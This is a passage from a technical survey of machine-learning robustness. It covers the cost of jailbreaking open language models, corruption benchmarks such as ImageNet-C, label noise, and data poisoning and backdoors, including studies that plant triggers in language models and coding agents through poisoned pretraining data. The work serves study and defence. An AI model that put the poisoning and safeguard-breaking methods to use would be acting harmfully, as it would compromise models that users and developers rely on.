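Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have limited budgets and will only carry out attacks that are worth the expense. If one model gives a harmful answer at the first attempt and another at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores them as equally unsafe, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break. In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor, and a defender can succeed by making it high enough.

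Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the effort needed to attack ten open models by counting the arithmetic operations that three types of attack used, with up to ten attempts per harmful request. Within one model family, the attack that needed the most computation took 20 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 400 trillion on one with 7 billion. The attack that needed the least took 8 trillion and 23 trillion, and it still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. An attacker can choose the attack that needs the least computation, so the larger model's practical advantage is closer to threefold than twentyfold.

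Extra safety training made one model somewhat more expensive to break with the two cheaper attacks, but raised the success rate of the most expensive attack from 36% to 67%. The cost of breaking the safety-trained model with the cheapest attack varied about fivefold between types of harm.

Even the running time of the slowest attacks would deter almost nobody. Running 200 harmful requests on a single graphics processor took up to an hour with the faster attacks (at most 18 seconds per request) and three to ten hours with the slowest (at most three minutes per request). Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that the amount of computation an attack needs can provide real security, as in cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than current technology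 can deliver. They do not accept this for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

A measurement of the resources an attack needs also covers only the attacks that someone tried. A better attack could need fewer resources, just as it can lower a robust accuracy figure. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to particular defences, and they tested no model with more than about eight billion parameters. Attackers can also reuse their work. When the researchers tried attacks developed on a small model against a larger one, 15% of the requests succeeded.

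The objection is stronger where attacks require scarce skills or many hours of work, or where a provider can detect repeated attempts and close the account. Under those conditions, a defence that eventually fails may still stop most attackers. Estimating the effect of these obstacles requires tests in which people attack the deployed system, because a count of arithmetic operations does not include them.

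## Tests with noise, blur and other natural corruption

Classifiers also fail without an attacker, when camera shake, frost on the lens or compression damages an image. Because this damage is not aimed at any particular model, researchers can test every classifier on the same damaged images without searching for the worst case. They do have to choose damage that resembles what a classifier will encounter in use.

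### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It consists of ImageNet photographs that software has damaged in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity. The test is meant to measure robustness to unfamiliar damage, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions.

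They score each network against AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + … + A_5,c),

where E_s,c is the network's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

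Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 92% and 98%. The sums are 250 and 400, so the network's corruption error for fog is 62.5%. If the sums for brightness are 150 and 250, its corruption error for brightness is 60%, and the mCE over the two corruptions is 61.25%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

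ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7, which means it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images, not that it gets 76.7% of them wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. ResNet-50's relative score is 105, so it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when images are damaged. Its advantage on damaged images therefore comes mainly from being more accurate in general.

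Scores also depend on how the images are stored. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on images with the most severe Gaussian noise, which adds a random draw from a normal distribution to every value. The network classified 57% of images correctly when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files. Those files contain the same kind of noise but also have slight JPEG compression, a difference people can hardly see.

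### Training on altered images

The simplest remedy is to train on noisy images. Earlier attempts had done little for corruptions other than noise, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that the amount of noise matters a great deal. They added strong Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of this gain came from the noise corruptions in the test, but accuracy on the other 12 types also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

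AugMix, introduced by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, uses a wider range of changes. The program makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three random operations such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the copies with one another and with the original, so that the result varies a lot but stays recognisable. An additional loss term penalises the network for giving different probabilities to the original and two such blends. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. (The starting point differs from 76.7 because the training setup was different, so scores are best compared within one paper.)

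Another approach is to repaint training photographs in the style of artworks, which makes surface texture a less reliable clue to the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding these copies lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Rusak and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-50, including one in which a second network learned to generate the most damaging noise it could while the classifier trained against it.

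| Training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise and stylised | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

DeepAugment produces stranger images by passing each photograph through a network built to compress or sharpen images, with that network's parameters and internal values randomly altered. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports an mCE of 60.4 for DeepAugment alone and 53.6 when combined with AugMix.

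Developers can also adjust a network after training. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training images. Suppose the values in one layer had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 during training, so the layer converted a strong response of 8 to (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If fog halves all the values, the same response is 4, and the layer, still using the training statistics, converts it to 0, the value for an average response. Recalculating the statistics on a batch of foggy images gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which restores the result to 2. This method, called test-time adaptation, needs no labels but requires a batch of images with similar damage. A single photograph, or a mixture of foggy and noisy ones, may give misleading statistics.

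### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Corruption tests measure average performance over many kinds of damage, whereas adversarial tests look for the worst change within a budget. Ford and colleagues showed that the two are closely linked for random noise. If a classifier is linear and mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

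d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. For a 32×32 colour image, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still be wrong on an image more than 20 times closer to the original.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. The distance PGD found was close to the prediction for most images, but far from it for some. In one case the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159.

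A theorem about the normal distribution gives a related limit for every classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. To raise this limit to 0.5 with σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about three in ten million. The theorem limits distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training made one digit classifier robust to small changes without improving its accuracy in noise, an exception to the general pattern.

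The link between adversarial robustness and accuracy in noise provides a quick check on new defences. Random noise is generated without using the model's gradients, so gradient masking cannot hide a weakness to it. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had already failed against better attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in noise.

### Why adversarial training can hurt in fog

The link is much weaker for other corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the difference by frequency. High-frequency changes, such as noise, differ sharply from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency changes, such as fog, vary gradually across the image. The table shows their accuracy figures on CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to small photographs. AutoAugment is a varied set of image operations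 that its designers selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the operations that change brightness and contrast, because the test includes those changes.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
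| Average of all types | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Both noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. Fog and low contrast disturb these patterns, and in tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Whether adversarial training helps depends on the score. It improved average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108, measured against the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. The mCE averages ratios of error rates to the baseline's, so it gives great weight to corruptions on which the baseline rarely fails. On shot noise, the error rate fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.53. On brightness, it rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6. The brightness change affects fewer images but moves the mCE more.

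Adversarial training does worse than ordinary training on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 29.1%, ten points below the ordinary network. Much of this gap may reflect its lower accuracy on clean images, which was about 15 points below that of the ordinary network.

Frequency does not fully explain how well a network handles corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in natural images.

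### Whether the gains carry over to real images

Augmentation might help only because the augmented training images resemble the test images. AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one of the remaining operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look like heavy JPEG compression. Eric Mintun and colleagues later argued that such similarity largely determines how much an augmentation helps, and found that recent methods did noticeably worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. A classifier's mCE is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle corruptions that appear in neither its training data nor the test.

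Rohan Taori and colleagues objected more broadly in 2020 that gains in robustness to artificial corruption do not carry over to naturally occurring changes in the data. Part of their evidence came from ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs intended to match the original ImageNet test set. Networks score 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and data augmentation barely helps.

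Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed this with new collections of real images. On 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped. On paintings, toys, embroidery and other depictions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%, although the training data was almost all photographs.

Their own results also support part of the objection. They trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. The error rate was 27.2% on new images from the same countries and 28.6% on images from an older camera, but 56.7% on images from France. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Both methods train on distorted copies of the original images, which don't show a network what French shopfronts look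 like. The gains appear to carry over when the real change affects texture and fine detail. The blurry photographs confirm this directly for blur, but not for the noise, weather or digital damage in ImageNet-C.

### Models trained on web-scale data

A test doesn't measure how a classifier handles unfamiliar changes to images if its training data already contain those changes. In the study by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, a network first trained on about a billion Instagram images had an error rate of 24.2% on artistic depictions, compared with 57.5% for the same design without that training. But people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, so the network may have seen such pictures before. When a ResNet-50 was trained with 14 million additional images from a more controlled collection, its error rate fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

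LAION-C, a benchmark from 2025, addresses this problem with distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. Zimmerli and colleagues similarly covered photographs with coloured geometric patterns and compared five models with six people. The people were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty. Under the heaviest pattern, the best model misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. Such patterns are further from everyday conditions than fog is, so these tests are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar inputs than of how they handle bad weather.

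### Typing errors, scanning errors and rewording

Accidental damage to text includes typos, mistakes by scanning software and changes of wording. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which language models were already moderately robust to many natural changes in their input, when image classifiers seemed fragile. Accuracy on familiar text did not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar text. Those models were far less capable than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often a typo changes an answer today.

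The design of ImageNet-C only partly suits text. A tester can add typing errors at five severities and count the correct answers, but must check that the errors haven't changed what the correct answer is. Blurring a photo rarely changes its correct label, but a small error in text can change the meaning. For example, if a scanner drops the zero from "50 mg", a model that correctly reads the resulting "5 mg" will get the dose wrong.

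To test robustness to rewording, a tester can ask a model the same question in several ways and count how often the answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich did something similar with short image sequences whose frames each differed slightly from the last. When an object's size changed a little between frames, one network changed its answer 15.6% of the time. This method needs no answer key, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score, so testers also need to measure accuracy.

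## Experiments with corrupted training data

The tests described so far alter the inputs to a finished classifier. Corrupted training data harms a classifier while it is still learning, and the resulting model can still pass every ordinary test.

Random label errors involve no attacker. A tired annotator marks a photograph of a cat as a dog, and nobody chooses which photographs this happens to. Poisoning is deliberate. Some attackers want the classifier to become less accurate overall, which its developer will notice when testing it on clean data. Others want it to get one particular input wrong, or want to plant a backdoor. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal either. (Poisoning can also make a model leak more about other people's records.)

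### Random label errors

Random errors do limited harm because they don't push the classifier in a consistent direction. For example, the learning rule in the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, the expected average shrinks to 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) of its proper length. Its direction, which alone determines the rule's predictions, stays the same. The noise in the average does not shrink, so the rule needs about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many examples to do equally well.

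Modern neural networks are also "extremely resilient" to large amounts of label noise, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper adds that noisy training data can even improve results on unfamiliar kinds of data.

A developer can increase this tolerance by changing the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. It has no upper limit, so a wrong label that the network considers 1% likely adds 4.6 to the loss, 44 times as much as a label it considers 90% likely. The loss 1 − p can never exceed 1. With K possible labels, its values for all the labels also add up to K − 1, whatever the network answers. If a share r of the labels has changed at random to one of the others, the average loss on the noisy labels is therefore

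(1 − rK/(K − 1)) × (loss on the correct labels) + r.

With ten labels and 40% of them wrong, the expected loss on the noisy labels is 0.56 times the clean loss plus 0.4, so the classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels is also the best one on the correct labels. The drawback is that the network learns slowly, because difficult examples barely influence training. When the network gives a correct label a probability of 1%, the gradient of 1 − p with respect to the label's score is 100 times smaller than that of −log p.

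Another remedy is to skip examples whose loss stays high early in training. Mislabelled examples are often among them, because networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. This method also skips some unusual examples with correct labels. Neither remedy is a dependable defence against poisoning. The calculation for the bounded loss assumes that errors are random, and an attacker's examples may be easy to learn, so they may not be skipped.

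### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained classifiers on 100 handwritten digits to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They misclassified 2–5% of new digits when the researchers added one random digit with the wrong label to the training data, and 15–20% when the researchers replaced that digit with an example computed to do as much harm as possible.

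Those figures come from individual runs, and results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment. They also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, although the attacker could use similar data instead. One example in 100 is a large share by current standards, and would amount to four million images in a collection of 400 million.

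Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a language model's general quality falls as the poisoned share of its training text, q, rises. They found that the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on clean text roughly follows C × q^a. They proved that if the training objective depends smoothly on q, the exponent a should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and at a standard length of training both a and C were larger for larger models. They suggest that the smooth theory fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, but for real language models they offer this only as a hypothesis.

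### Poisoning aimed at particular inputs

An attacker who wants only one input misclassified can succeed by poisoning much less of the training data. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.001% of an uncurated dataset was enough for some attacks of this kind. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites a 2021 comparison in which the success of many attacks changed greatly with the evaluation settings, but adds that the attacks still succeed in many scenarios.

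### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a backdoor can go unnoticed when a customer pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy. The backdoored digit classifier got 0.48% of clean digits wrong, compared with 0.50% for one trained without the backdoor. But it gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of digits that carried the trigger.

They then backdoored a detector of American road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the network classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

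Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on Swedish road signs, and it then classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger sticker. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 percentage points when the sticker was present. However, this attacker had unusual power because they controlled the whole training process. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues report success when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually insert.

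### Filtering by unusual representations

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors by adding as few as 250 poisoned images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They then found that the poisoned images stood out in the network's representations, the internal numbers by which it encodes each image. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
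2. For each label, collect the representations of all training images with that label.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images and train a new network from scratch.

The filter works because the trigger predicts the label so well that the network learns to weight it heavily, which moves poisoned images away from the rest. The raw pixels showed no such separation. Tran and colleagues also proved that the filter can separate poisoned from clean images when the two groups' averages are at least σ × √(6/q) apart, where q is the poisoned share of a label's images and neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. This distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% to about 24σ at 1%.

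In 16 main experiments, the backdoors worked on 74% to nearly 100% of images with the trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the experiments. The retrained networks gave the attacker's label to at most 8.3% of images with the trigger, and this rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The user has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it would discard 750 of the 5,000 images in each clean class. The filter also works only if the attack leaves a trace it can detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a different kind of backdoor, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The researchers ran the filter only on the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images, but it found no poisoned images in most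 tests and about half of them in one. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors of adversarial examples that had a similar weakness.

### Deep partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee that holds however the attacker designs the poison, rather than trying to detect it. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on the example itself. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. An inserted example enters only one group, so it can change only one vote.

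Suppose 620 of 1,000 models vote for the leading class, 300 for the runner-up and 80 for other classes. The attacker does best by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up, since each moved vote cuts the lead of 320 by two. After 159 inserted examples, the leader still wins by at least 461 to 459. One more could produce a tie at 460, which a fixed rule settles, so 160 insertions are also safe if the rule favours the leader. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion and may affect two groups, so a guarantee against 159 insertions covers only 79 altered examples.

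Like the certificates for test inputs, this certificate applies to a single prediction and does not show that the prediction is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

Dividing the data lowers accuracy. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 model learns from about 50 images. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed label.

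| Images | What the attacker may change | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Insert or delete examples | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | Insert or delete examples | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete examples | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete examples | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete examples | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
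| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

An ordinary network in the experiments of Tran and colleagues scored 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Its design was different, so the defence does not explain the whole gap, but a loss of 20 to almost 50 points would rule out most uses. A lead of 620 votes to 300 is unlikely on these photographs, since a single model trained on 50 of them is right only 23% of the time. On digits, the 1,200 models are right 77% of the time on average, so such leads are realistic.

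Accuracy depends heavily on the threat model. It stays near 90% in the last row, where the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then safely learn its representations from all the images, and only the labels have to be split among the models.

Finite Aggregation, from the 2022 paper of that name, tries to improve the guarantee by reusing each example in several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If that is right, there is little left to gain, because partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. Differential privacy also limits the influence of single records, by adding noise.

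### Poisoning web-scale datasets

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get material into the training data. Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets to see whether this was realistic. Many large image collections were lists of links, and the material behind a link could change after the curators had checked it. Some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is at least 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets.

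Wikipedia had a different weakness. Dataset builders use periodic snapshots of the site, which are taken on a predictable schedule. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot can include an edit that they later remove. According to a later summary of this work, an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way.

Controlling 0.01% of the images does not guarantee a successful attack, because earlier attacks at that level assumed control of the captions too, and here the captions were fixed. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which reject any file that has changed since the curators indexed it, even if the change is harmless, such as resizing an image.

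### The 250-document study

These figures are percentages, and a percentage of a language model's training text can be enormous. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of that text, larger models would be safer because they train on more of it. In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that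 amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions and trained three models for each combination of settings.

The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure and appears without further training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may not show until developers have trained the model to write code. The researchers compared each model's output on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then visibly degraded.

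The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to weaken the backdoor.

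Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. One backdoor made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A more harmful backdoor, which made a chat model comply with dangerous requests, also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they were in the fine-tuning data. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success.

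Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to insert a fixed number of documents. The experiments support this only in part. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, leading models are much larger, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues. In earlier work, backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safeguards were harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

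### Follow-up work from 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of what outsiders add to websites reaches a training set. In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had public comments. In simulations that affected no live website, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed developers' filters for poor material. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools.

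Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In the same study, rewriting removed the effect of poison meant to make a model produce gibberish. The 250-document study tested this kind of poison, so its result may overstate the danger of that attack. About two-thirds of planted false claims remained after rewriting.

Behaviours planted through poisoned data must also survive post-training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four planted behaviours, including gibberish and false beliefs, survived post-training, while jailbreaking survived less well.

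In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to cause a far more harmful behaviour, making an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts.

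| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that a user's own request may contain | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker must place in the agent's reading | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the program, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. But the 0.1% share was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 2025 study's figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to this behaviour with that trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with fewer documents.

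The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. The results may differ because a general preference can come up in ordinary post-training conversations, which may correct it, while clean data seldom include a backdoor's trigger. The models also differed in size and training, so the question remains open.

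Protecting a language model against 250 poisoned documents with partition aggregation would take at least 500 models, each trained on at most a five-hundredth of the text, because k models can guarantee a result against at most k/2 inserted documents, even if they all agree. Filtering the data is more practical, but it would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the attack has to produce a harmful command whatever its trigger looks like.

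## Experiments on what robust models learn

A classifier learns a backdoor because the planted pattern predicts the label. Ordinary photographs may also contain predictive patterns that nobody planted and that people overlook. If so, some adversarial examples fool a classifier because it is responding to evidence that was reliable in its training data, not because it is malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on images whose labels look wrong to people.

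### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from an image a "feature". With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but the attacker can bring its average to zero or below.

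Suppose a classifier can use two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right label 84% of the time. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 98% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 can move the second measurement's average from 0.2 to −0.2, which makes its sign usually wrong, but can lower the first's only from 1 to 0.6. Training for clean accuracy favours the second measurement because the loss doesn't depend on how easily an attacker could change it.

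### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment tests whether photographs contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Change the image with 100 PGD steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
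4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it is still plainly a cat, now with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

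| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images, when guessing would give 10%, and the next class's label to only 16.2%. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have labelled ordinary cats "deer" and got nearly every test image wrong. Only the small change made in step 3 connected the training images with the label "deer". The new network learned to recognise real deer, which it could not have done from a quirk of the first network, so the change must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

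In a control experiment, an adversarially trained network replaced the ordinary one in the first step. Small changes to an image rarely alter such a network's answer, so the changes made with it should add few useful patterns. A network trained on the resulting images gave only 5.8% of test images the correct label and 65.5% the next class's label.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they chose another image at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted images without any adversarial examples.

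| Training method and images (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

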